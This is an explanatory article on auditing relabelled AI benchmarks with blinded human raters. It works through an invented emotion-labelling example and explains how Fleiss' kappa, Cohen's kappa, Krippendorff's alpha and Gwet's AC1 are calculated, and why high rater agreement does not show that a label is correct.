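# Auditing relabelled benchmarks with blinded human raters: agreement statistics and evidence of accuracy

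## Labels, audits and the claim that a new label is better

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a method of scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question, or item, pairs an input with a label, which is the answer or category that the benchmark records as correct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that researchers also call the label the reference, the gold answer or the ground truth. The label may be a number in an arithmetic benchmark or the name of an animal in an image benchmark.

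In benchmarks made up of conversations, the item is often a turn, which Jurafsky and Martin define in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) as a single contribution from one speaker to a dialogue. A turn can be as short as "OK" or run to several sentences. Its label may describe what the speaker is doing (asking, accepting, apologising) or feeling. *EmotionLines* (2018), a corpus built partly from scripts of the television series *Friends*, has seven emotion labels: neutral, joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Five crowd workers read each dialogue and labelled every turn, and the emotion with the most votes became the turn's label.

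### How wrong labels distort a score

To score a model, a program compares the model's outputs with the labels and counts the matches. Evaluators commonly report the proportion of correct outputs across all items, according to NIST's *New Report*. They often call this the model's accuracy, but "score" is safer when the accuracy of the labels is in doubt. In an automated evaluation, as *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines it, no person directly judges whether individual answers are correct, so a wrong label can go unnoticed.

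The damage goes in two directions. A model loses credit when it gives the correct answer to a mislabelled item, and it gains credit when it repeats the error, a point that *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) makes about a benchmark of scanned documents. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Take 1,000 turns, of which 100 have a wrong label, and two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
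| Correct answers on the 900 well-labelled turns | 810 | 800 |
| Correct answers on the 100 mislabelled turns | 80 | 20 |
| Repeats of the wrong label on those 100 turns | 10 | 70 |
| Score with the original labels | 82% | 87% |
| Score with every label correct | 89% | 82% |

Model B scores higher than the other model on the original labels but is less accurate. It might have learned from training data with the same kind of mistake, so that it reproduces the errors. Correcting the labels lowers its score by five points and raises the other model's by seven, so nobody can tell from a rise or fall alone whether the labels have improved. *SoK* (2026), a review of benchmarks for classifying encrypted network traffic, also observes that lower scores can accompany a better benchmark.

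These errors also persist. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes labels that stay unchanged after release and that makers of later benchmarks copy, mistakes included. This is a good reason to relabel, but revised labels also come from people or models and can be wrong too.

### From a suspicion to an audit

Relabelling begins when somebody doubts a label. A researcher may look through a model's supposed mistakes and find that the model was right, or several strong models may disagree with the same label. The item is then flagged, and people, a model, or both together decide on a new label. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models picked out the doubtful items and people set the final labels. The task was to work out which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Other teams let a model write the revised labels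 on its own. Either way, the team may then run an audit, in which a small rater panel judges the original and revised labels on a sample of the same items. The raters, often three to five people, produced neither set of labels.

In an invented example, a benchmark contains 5,000 dialogue turns, each with one of the seven emotion labels above. Under the benchmark's rule, the correct label is the emotion the speaker expresses in the turn, read together with the turns before it. In one dialogue, Maya tells her flatmate Tom that she has got the job in Leeds. Tom answers, "Oh. No, that's great. When do you move out?" The original label for Tom's turn is joy. A language model later went through the whole benchmark and changed 600 labels, including this one, which it changed to sadness.

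The researchers cannot afford to have people judge all 600 changes, so they draw 150 at random, including Tom's turn. Choosing the 150 most convincing changes would have made the relabelling look more accurate than it was. Because the sample includes only turns that the model changed, the audit can support a claim about those 600 but not about the other 4,400, some of which may well have wrong labels that the model missed. An estimate for the whole benchmark would require sampling the unchanged turns as well.

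The researchers add 20 control items to the 150. These are turns whose correct judgement they already know ("We won! We actually won!"). A rater who gets several of them wrong is careless or has misunderstood the task. *EmoWOZ* (2021), an emotion corpus of conversations with task-oriented dialogue systems, used more than 1,000 obvious utterances as controls. The research team labelled these themselves, hid them in the crowd workers' assignments, and reviewed by hand the submissions of any worker who did not score above 80% on them.

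The researchers next hide which label is the original. They give each of five raters a sheet with the dialogue up to and including Tom's reply, followed by the two candidate labels in a form that doesn't identify their source. If the model wrote a justification for its change, the researchers leave it out. Raters who work under these conditions are blinded, but authors also use that word for a stricter arrangement in which raters see no existing label, so a reader of an audit needs to check what was on the sheet.

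For every turn, the researchers toss a coin to decide which label goes on the left. Some raters favour the left-hand box, especially late in a session, so a revised label that was always on the left would get extra votes because of its position. The researchers also shuffle the turns separately for each rater, so that the raters don't all grow tired at the same items. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), in which three people rated recordings of voice assistants, gives this reason for shuffling.

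Each rater then works through the sheets alone. They may answer that joy fits better, sadness fits better, both fit equally or neither fits. On Tom's turn, three raters choose sadness, one chooses joy and one answers that both fit. The researchers lock all the answers before anyone compares them, so that no rater can change an answer to match a colleague's. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) used the same procedure in an audit with two annotators.

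The researchers then combine the votes. They decided beforehand that a label wins a turn if at least three of the five raters choose it, so Tom's turn counts for the revised label. *MELD* (2018), which relabelled the utterances of *EmotionLines*, instead removed those on which its three annotators could not agree. That keeps the data clean, but in an audit it would also exclude some of the hardest turns. Adjudication keeps them, and either the raters discuss the split turns or another judge settles them. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), the adjudicator records an independent judgement before seeing what the raters wrote, which is shown in random order and without names.

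Tom's raters chose between two labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), a study of ten test sets, built on this format. In a second format, raters score each label separately. They see the turn with "joy" on one page and with "sadness" on another, and rate how well each label fits. Raters can also label afresh, seeing the dialogue and the list of seven emotions but neither existing label. The three annotators in *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of explanations for emotions in dialogue, worked this way.

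### Agreement, preference and accuracy

Suppose that over the 150 turns the revised label wins 96 times, the original wins 31 times, and neither wins the other 23. The claims that the raters agreed, that they preferred the new labels, and that the new labels are more accurate are separate, and each can be true while the others are false.

Reliability is the extent to which raters consistently give the same judgement. Researchers often summarise it with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce. High agreement does not mean that the raters preferred the new labels. If all five raters had picked the original label on all 150 turns, they would have agreed perfectly and the relabelling would have been a failure.

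Preference shows which label raters favour, and it can be strong where agreement is weak. If exactly three of the five raters choose the revised label on every turn, but a different three from one turn to the next, the revised label wins all 150 turns. Five raters form ten pairs, but only four match on each turn, three within the majority and one within the minority. Observed agreement (the share of rater pairs that give the same judgement, averaged over items) is therefore 40%, which the count of 150 wins doesn't show.

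A rater's preference also depends on which labels are offered. Tom's "Oh" could well express surprise. A rater who thinks so should answer that neither label fits, but many will choose sadness because it is less wrong than joy.

Accuracy is how often a label matches the correct answer under the benchmark's stated rule, so the wording of that rule can make the majority's label wrong. Suppose the guidelines for Tom's benchmark also tell annotators to label the emotion the speaker puts into words and ignore any feeling the speaker seems to be hiding. Tom's words are "that's great", so the correct label would be joy, and the three raters who chose sadness would be wrong even though they understood Tom. If all five had chosen sadness, the audit would show full agreement and a unanimous preference for an incorrect label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) warns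 of this situation, in which annotators agree because they all misread the concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way.

An audit of accuracy therefore needs raters who know the rule and judge each label against it. The comparison between old and new labels depends only on the discordant items, where exactly one of the two labels is correct. If both labels are correct or both are wrong, the item adds the same amount to each set's count of correct labels.

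### Where the correct answer comes from

How far anyone can settle accuracy depends on the subject. Some answers can be checked without relying on opinion. A geometry item that Land and Bikel reproduce gives a triangle with an angle of 93° at one corner and an exterior angle of 130° at another, and asks for the angle at the third. The exterior angle equals the sum of the two interior angles opposite it, so the answer is 130 − 93 = 37 degrees. If the label were 47, this calculation would show that it was wrong, even if every rater had agreed with it.

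The question of whether an X-ray shows a fracture also has a correct answer, but most people can't supply it. Untrained raters could all confidently agree on the wrong answer, so the audit needs raters with the relevant training. Even trained raters will not always agree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, gives medical imaging as a field in which experts' labels vary.

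Emotion is harder still, because there may be no single correct answer. *GoEmotions* (2020) allowed for this by letting raters select several emotions for the same text. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which deals with whether one sentence follows from another, separates plain errors from cases where people choose different labels for good reasons. Tom's turn could easily be one of those cases. Harvey and colleagues would distinguish two possible causes, ambiguity and impossibility. The task is ambiguous if the instructions don't settle whether annotators should label what Tom feels or what he puts into words, and rewriting the instructions can fix that. It is impossible if the transcript doesn't contain enough information. "That's great" would express different emotions in a flat voice and a bright one, and no instruction can restore a tone of voice that the transcript left out. *MELD* dealt with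 this problem by having annotators watch the video clips, whereas the annotators for *EmotionLines* had only the text.

If joy and sadness are both defensible labels for Tom's turn, the relabelling replaced one acceptable answer with another and left accuracy unchanged, whichever label the raters preferred. Land and Bikel consider items without a stable best answer poorly suited to a benchmark, because the scoring treats each label as the truth. It may be better to accept both labels for such a turn, or to drop the item, than to have raters vote on which to keep.

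## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated and what its value means

Raters who guess still agree some of the time. If three people ignored the dialogue and tossed a coin to choose between two labels for every turn, about half of all rater pairs would match, so 60% agreement is only about 10 percentage points better than coin tossing. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, corrects for this chance agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) describes it as an extension to many raters of Scott's pi, a two-rater statistic from 1955.

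### The calculation, step by step

Take an audit in which three raters judge 100 relabelled turns, and on each turn every rater must choose the original or the revised label. (The audit of Tom's dialogue also allowed "both" and "neither", but two answers keep the arithmetic short.)

The calculation starts with a single turn. Three raters form three pairs. If all three choose the same label, every pair matches and the agreement on that turn is 1. If they split two to one, only one pair matches and the agreement is 1/3. For any number of raters *r*, with *a* votes for the revised label and *b* for the original, the formula is:

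agreement on a turn = [*a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] / [*r*(*r* − 1)]

A two-to-one split gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3, because one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Each additional category adds a term to the numerator. The observed agreement is the mean of this value over all the turns.

Chance agreement comes from the votes as a whole. Put all 300 votes into one pool and work out what share of them went to each label. If a share *p* went to the revised label, two votes drawn at random from the pool would both be for the revised label with probability *p*², and both for the original with probability (1 − *p*)². The sum of the two is the chance agreement. Then:

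kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything (with one exception, described below), 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

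In panel A, 50 turns get three votes for the revised label, 25 get two, 15 get one and 10 get none. The raters are unanimous on 60 turns and split on 40, so observed agreement is (60 × 1 + 40 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.733. The revised label gets 150 + 50 + 15 = 215 of the 300 votes, or 71.7%, and the original gets 28.3%. Chance agreement is 0.717² + 0.283² = 0.594. Kappa is therefore (0.733 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.34.

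Here is the same calculation for two more panels:

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes for "revised" | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 90, 10, 0, 0 |
| Turns the revised label wins | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of all votes for "revised" | 71.7% | 50% | 96.7% |
| Observed agreement | 0.733 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Chance agreement | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.936 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.87 | −0.03 |

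Panel B has by far the highest kappa, but its raters preferred the original and revised labels equally often. In Panel C, the revised label won the vote on every turn, unanimously on 90 of them, yet that panel has the lowest kappa. Ranking the three relabellings by kappa would therefore be misleading.

### Why a clean sweep can score below zero

In both panels B and C, 280 of the 300 rater pairs match (there are three pairs for each of 100 turns). Kappa differs only because the agreement expected by chance differs. In panel B the votes are evenly divided, so 150 pairs would be expected to match by chance, and the observed count is 130 higher. In panel C, 290 of the 300 votes are for the revised label, so two votes drawn from that pool will nearly always match. The number of matches expected by chance is 280.67, and kappa is negative because the observed count is two-thirds of a pair lower.

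Those two-thirds of a pair reflect how the ten votes for the original label were spread across turns. If the votes had been spread at random, two would sometimes have fallen on the same turn and formed a matching pair. In panel C, each fell on a different turn, so no two raters agreed that the original label was better.

With votes coded this way, kappa measures whether raters agree about *which* turns favour the revised label and which favour the original. Panel B's raters agree very well on this. Panel C's raters favoured the revised label on nearly every turn, and on the few turns where one of them favoured the original, no other rater did. Those votes could result from a relabelling that was right every time or from bored raters choosing "revised" without much thought, and the votes alone cannot distinguish these cases.

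In the five-rater example from the previous section, where the revised label won every turn by three votes to two, observed agreement is 0.40, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is −0.25. This is the lowest value possible with five raters, since the minimum for *r* raters is −1/(*r* − 1). Negative values are hard to interpret beyond their sign, and *Measurement in Health and Disease* treats only values between 0 and 1 as having any useful meaning.

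### Coding votes by source or by screen position

The panels above code each vote as "original" or "revised". The raters saw only a left-hand and a right-hand label, in an order set by a coin toss, so a spreadsheet exported straight from the rating software may well record "left" and "right" instead.

If all three raters saw the same arrangement of a given turn, recoding their votes by side doesn't change observed agreement, because two raters who chose the same label also chose the same side. But it does change the pooled shares. If the coin put the revised label on the left for half of panel C's unanimous turns and half of its split turns, then 45 turns have three votes for "left", 5 have two, 5 have one and 45 have none. These are the same counts as panel B's, so kappa rises from −0.03 to 0.87 even though no rater chose a different label. Panel A's kappa rises from 0.34 to about 0.47.

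Both values are correct, but they compare the raters with different baselines. Coding by position compares them with people who toss a coin to choose between the two labels on the sheet. It suits a reader who wants to know whether another rater would have picked the same label. Coding by source compares them with people who pick the revised label at the panel's overall rate without looking at the turn. An audit report needs to state which coding it used, and ideally the team chose it before seeing the votes, since −0.03 and 0.87 are far enough apart that a team could otherwise choose the coding that gives the more flattering value.

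Two other ways of coding the choices are mistakes. The first is to code by position when the software randomised the left-right order separately for each rater. "Left" then refers to different labels for different raters, which reduces agreement to roughly half and kappa to roughly zero, whatever the raters thought. The second is to record the name of the chosen emotion and calculate kappa over all seven emotions. If the emotions are equally common, this sets chance agreement at only 1/7, but raters who could choose only between joy and sadness on a given turn would agree half the time by guessing. Random guessing would therefore give a kappa of about 0.42.

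### The prevalence effect

The drop in kappa when most votes fall in one category is known as the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made it widely known among medical researchers. Gwet gives an example in which two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other 7, so they match on 94.4% of cases, but the coefficient is −0.029.

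Gwet also worked out how this happens when the raters' skill stays constant. If every rater is right 90% of the time in both categories and they make their mistakes independently, two of them will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of turns, regardless of how the turns are split between the categories. Kappa still changes a great deal with that split. The last row of this table shows AC1, a coefficient that Gwet proposed as a replacement for kappa.

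| Share of turns on which the revised label is correct | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

This is a particular problem for relabelling audits because better relabelling makes the correct votes more lopsided, which lowers kappa for raters of the same quality. A team whose changes were all correct would get a lower kappa than a team whose changes were right half the time.

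Gwet regards a low kappa despite high raw agreement as a defect in the formula, and argues that it estimates chance agreement badly when one category dominates. There is also a decent case for defending kappa. If 99% of turns belong to one category, a sample of 100 contains about one turn that could show whether the raters can recognise the other category. A low kappa reflects how little evidence the sample provides about that ability, and high raw agreement can hide this lack of evidence.

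Suppose panel C's researchers had mixed in 20 control turns, on which the original label was known to be right, and all three raters had chosen that label every time. Kappa over all 120 turns would be 0.82, and more importantly, the result would rule out boredom as an explanation for the raters' answers. But a team can also raise kappa by adding easy controls, so the report should give kappa for the audited turns separately.

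It also helps to report agreement for each category separately, measured as how often another rater's vote on the same turn matches a vote for that category. In panel A, agreement is 53% for the original label and 81% for the revised label. In panel B, both figures are 93%. In panel C, they are 0% and 97%, which describe the raters' votes far better than the panel's kappa of −0.03 does.

Kappa is undefined when every rater gives every item the same label. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested relays, which are services that resell access to language models. Two of the team marked the models' answers on sheets that hid where each answer came from. In one batch they agreed on all 105 answers to which both had given a definite mark, and kappa was 1.0 because they had used both marks. They also agreed on all six answers in a supplement, but every answer got the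 same mark. Chance agreement was then 1, so the formula became (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), or zero divided by zero, and Wu and colleagues correctly report this kappa as undefined rather than 1.0. They used Cohen's kappa, the two-rater relative of Fleiss' kappa, but both are undefined in this case. If a panel voted unanimously for the revised label on all 100 turns, Fleiss' kappa would be undefined, and if one rater then switched one vote, it would be −0.003.

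### When the majority hides the disagreement

A low kappa can reflect real disagreement rather than an artefact. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of conversations in which a language model wrote the user's turns. To find out whether these turns sounded natural, they recruited 38 people and had three of them rate each conversation turn by turn on a four-point scale. After the team merged the scale into natural and unnatural, the majority of raters called 82.1% of 421 turns natural, and kappa was 0.057.

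The two figures are consistent, although the first looks good and the second looks bad. If raters never read the turns and answered "natural" at random 73% of the time, at least two out of three would say "natural" on 3 × 0.73² − 2 × 0.73³, or 82.1%, of turns. All three would say "unnatural" on 0.27³, or 2.0%, of turns, and the real panel did so on 2.6%. The published majority is therefore about what raters would produce without reading the turns.

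Attentive raters can still produce a low kappa. Zheng and colleagues found that individual raters called anywhere from 11.9% to 100% of their turns natural, which points to very different ideas of what "natural" means. They also note that only 14.2% of the disagreements involved the two ends of the scale, and they attribute the low kappa to fine grading in a subjective task. Perhaps the turns were all about equally natural and the raters drew the line in different places. But in that case the 82.1% depends heavily on which 38 people signed up, and the votes are poor evidence about which particular turns are unnatural.

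### The Landis and Koch bands

Most papers turn kappa into a word, and most take the word from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints it beside a slightly adapted version that Altman published in 1991:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
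| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

The cut-offs are not based on any experiment or calculation. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary and offered them to help discuss one example, in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Fleiss later suggested a different set, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Panel A's kappa of 0.34 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's.

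The arbitrary cut-offs matter more because the meaning of a given kappa depends on prevalence. In the table above, the label falls from "substantial" to "slight" as prevalence changes, even though every rater is right 90% of the time.

Kappa also depends on the number of categories. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong categories. Their kappa is 0.49, or "moderate", with two equally common categories, but 0.69, or "substantial", with ten, even though they agree slightly less often with ten (72.5% of the time instead of 74.5%). The same scale of labels therefore can't be used for both an audit with two options and a study with seven emotions.

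Whether a kappa is high enough also depends on what the ratings are for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes this point about medical measurements, and it applies to benchmark labels too. A kappa of 0.5 might be fine for estimating roughly how many of 600 changed labels were improvements, because individual errors partly cancel out. The same kappa would be worrying if each turn's majority vote became its new label in the benchmark. Even a kappa in the highest band doesn't show whether the raters applied the right rule.

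A paper that describes its kappa with a verbal label such as "fair" or "moderate" should also report the kappa value and the raters' votes. The only good use of these labels is to show readers new to kappa that a value like 0.3 is on the low side.

### When another coefficient fits better

**Cohen's kappa** is for two raters who both judge every item. It uses the same final formula as Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each label. If one rater chooses "revised" on 60% of turns and the other on 30%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. Fleiss' kappa pools the votes, so it can be calculated without knowing who cast each one, and different people can judge different turns as long as every turn gets the same number of votes. For more than two raters, Gwet mentions a 1980 proposal to average Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters.

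Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own habits, so it can rise when those habits differ more, even if the raters match equally often. When two raters match on 70 of 100 turns and both choose "revised" 60 times, Cohen's kappa is 0.38. If they still match on 70 but one chooses "revised" 60 times and the other only 30, it rises to 0.44, because raters with such different habits would match less often by chance. Fleiss' kappa rises only from 0.38 to 0.39. In an audit, one rater favouring the revised labels more than the other is a problem, and it seems wrong for that bias to raise the score.

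**Krippendorff's alpha** is the practical choice when votes are missing or when some turns have three raters and others five. It is calculated from disagreements instead of agreements and corrects slightly for small samples. With complete data, it is very close to Fleiss' kappa. Panel A has an alpha of 0.346 and a kappa of 0.343. Panel C's alpha is still −0.03, so the prevalence effect applies to alpha too. Zheng and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.069 and a kappa of 0.057.

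A weighted kappa suits ratings that have an order, such as scores from 0 to 10 for how well each label fits. Ordinary kappa counts scores of 9 and 8 as a full disagreement, the same as scores of 9 and 2. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the scores divided by the largest possible squared distance, which gives 0.01 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients like this often suit text annotation better, but make the resulting value even harder to interpret.

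*TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) includes an example in which a single grade makes kappa negative although the raters otherwise nearly agree. The software collects 0-to-10 grades for facts that a program has extracted from text, and the example uses invented grades from three raters on four items. On three items, the raters are within a point of each other. On the other, two raters give 9 and 10 and the third gives 3. The weighted kappa is −0.32. Because 11 of the 12 grades lie between 7 and 10, very little disagreement is expected by chance, and the single 3 accounts for most of the observed disagreement. If that rater had given a 9, kappa would have been about 0.42.

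Lamichhane and Yue say that the value is unstable with four items and serves only as an illustration. Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations to estimate that a weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale (*Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*).

**Gwet's AC1** is the usual suggestion when the votes are lopsided. It keeps the form (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) and replaces the chance term. Gwet reasons that raters guess on some items only, namely those where they don't know the answer. When at least one of two raters is guessing between two categories, they match half the time. The remaining problem is how often anyone guesses, which nobody can observe. Gwet estimates it from the pooled votes as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when the votes are evenly divided, as they would be if everyone tossed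 coins, and close to 0 when nearly all of them go one way. Half of that gives:

AC1 = (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For *q* categories, *e* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all of them, divided by *q* − 1. In panel C, *e* is 2 × 0.967 × 0.033 = 0.064, and AC1 is (0.933 − 0.064) / (1 − 0.064) = 0.93. Gwet's example with 125 people goes from −0.029 to 0.94. The panels now look like this:

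| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, votes coded by source | 0.34 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Fleiss' kappa, votes coded by screen position | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, votes coded by source | 0.35 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1, votes coded by source | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

AC1 gives panel C the score most people would intuitively want, but it gives the bored raters the same score. Three people who press "revised" 96.7% of the time without reading anything would match on 93.6% of pairs and get an AC1 of 0.93, while their Fleiss' kappa would be about 0. The AC1 formula assumes that lopsided votes mean hardly anyone was guessing, which is reasonable for careful clinicians but less reasonable for paid crowd workers at the end of a long session.

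AC1 also depends on prevalence. In the table of raters who are right 90% of the time, it rises from 0.64 to 0.78 as the categories become more unequal. Gwet would reply that under his model the true reliability of those raters is 0.78 throughout, and that AC1 gets close to it exactly where kappa fails. This is true, but the model assumes that raters are wrong only when they guess, whereas the worry in an audit of disputed labels is that they will make confident mistakes.

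Another problem is that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, but researchers describe its values with the terms used for kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders, one pair's diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, that kappa is "moderate" and that AC1 is "substantial", although both describe the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply that scale to AC1 at all. Nobody has established a separate scale for AC1, according to *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of marks in children's teeth that therefore reported both coefficients. Reporting both is sensible for label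 audits too, provided that the vote counts (such as "90, 10, 0, 0") also appear, because readers can quickly calculate any of these coefficients from them.

### Putting an interval on kappa

A different sample of 100 turns would have produced a different kappa. The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate how different, and it needs no formula for the standard error. For panel A it goes like this:

1. Draw 100 turns at random from the 100 in the audit, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some turns appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each turn's three votes together.
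2. Calculate kappa for this new set from scratch, including the pooled shares and the chance agreement.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval.

Panel A's interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so 100 turns are too few to tell whether its agreement is "fair" or "moderate". Panel B's runs from about 0.78 to 0.93. If the audit took several turns from each dialogue, step 1 should draw whole dialogues, because turns from the same dialogue tend to be easy or hard together and drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow.

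Panel C's interval of about −0.06 to −0.02 doesn't prove that the raters disagree, even though it is very narrow and lies wholly below zero. The sample contains no turn that the original label won, so no resample can contain one either. Every resample is a mixture of three-to-nothing and two-to-one votes for the revised label, and any mixture that includes a split turn has a slightly negative kappa. (About one resample in 38,000 would contain no split turns, and its kappa would be undefined.) If the full set of 600 changed labels includes a few turns where all three raters would choose the original, the true kappa could be well above this interval. Bootstrapping can't make up for a tiny sample either, because it only reuses the sampled items, and four items allow at most 35 different resamples.

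The methods above account only for chance in which turns were drawn. The raters are also a sample, usually a much smaller one. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the existing variance formulas accounted for the sampling of items but not the sampling of raters. The resampling procedure above has the same limitation because it keeps the same three raters in every resample. No statistical method fixes this well with so few raters, but researchers can calculate agreement for each pair to see whether one rater stands out.

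Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, compared pairs of raters and traced low agreement to one person. Three raters decided whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. In the second round of annotation, on 120 texts, their AC1 was 0.62. In the third round, a new rater replaced one of them, and AC1 fell to 0.22 on 150 other texts. Both the texts and the panel had changed, so the overall AC1 could not identify the cause, but the pairwise figures could. The two returning raters had an AC1 of 0.52 with each other in the second round and 0.49 in the third, while the new rater's figures with them were 0.08 and 0.11. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

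The choice of coefficient partly explains the size of the fall. Observed agreement, averaged over pairs of raters, did fall from 74% to 60%. But the new rater's many positive votes also made the pooled votes more evenly split, which greatly raised AC1's estimate of chance agreement. Calculated from the published figures, Fleiss' kappa would have been about 0.21 in the second round and 0.16 in the third. By that measure, agreement was already weak before the new rater joined, and the new rater lowered it only slightly.

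## Why agreement between raters does not show that a label is correct

Kappa is calculated from the raters' votes, not from the correct answers, so inferring accuracy from it requires an assumption about how the raters make mistakes. The majority vote can be very accurate even with a mediocre kappa if the raters' mistakes are unrelated. But if they all make the same mistake, kappa can be perfect while the majority is wrong.

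### From accuracy to kappa

Suppose three raters choose between the original and the revised label on every turn. Each label is correct on half of the turns, each rater is right 80% of the time, and the raters make mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), since there is only one wrong label to pick. Observed agreement is therefore 0.68 on average. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36.

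The majority of three independent raters, each 80% accurate, is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, even though the panel's kappa is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

For raters who are each right with probability *a*, the same steps give

kappa = (2*a* − 1)²

| Each rater is right | Expected kappa | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
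|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Adding raters improves the majority vote but does not change the expected kappa, because kappa depends on how often pairs of raters agree. The formula requires the options to be chosen equally often, which coding the votes by screen position achieves.

Inferring accuracy from kappa gives two answers. A kappa of 0.36 fits raters who are right 80% of the time and raters who are right 20% of the time equally well, and the majority vote of the second group would be wrong on 89.6% of turns. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the extreme case of two raters who always choose the wrong one of two answers and so agree perfectly. Most raters do better than a coin toss on most tasks, but we can't learn that from the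 votes alone.

### Raters who make the same mistake

The three raters could each still be right on 80% of turns but make all their mistakes on the same ones. They might all misread the rule as described earlier, and label what the speaker seems to feel instead of the emotion put into words. The two readings give the same label on 80 of 100 turns. On the other 20, including Tom's "that's great", all three raters choose the same wrong label. Every vote is unanimous and kappa is 1, but the majority label is correct on only 80 turns.

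The middle column of the next table shows a mixed case, in which everyone mislabels the same 10 of the 100 turns and the raters' other mistakes are independent.

| | No shared mistakes | Half of each rater's mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected kappa | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
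| Majority of a very large panel is right | nearly 100% | 90% | 80% |

Kappa rises from left to right as the majority becomes less accurate, so choosing the panel with the highest kappa would mean choosing the least accurate majority. Hiring more raters wouldn't help with mistakes that the raters share.

The left-hand column is based on the assumption that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Once the correct label of a turn is known, learning that one rater got it wrong should not change the probability that another did. The votes themselves are still correlated, because accurate raters all tend towards the correct label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the requirement that a rater's answer depend on the item only through its true label. Any given rater would then have to find every turn whose correct label is joy equally easy, which is hard to believe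 of real dialogue.

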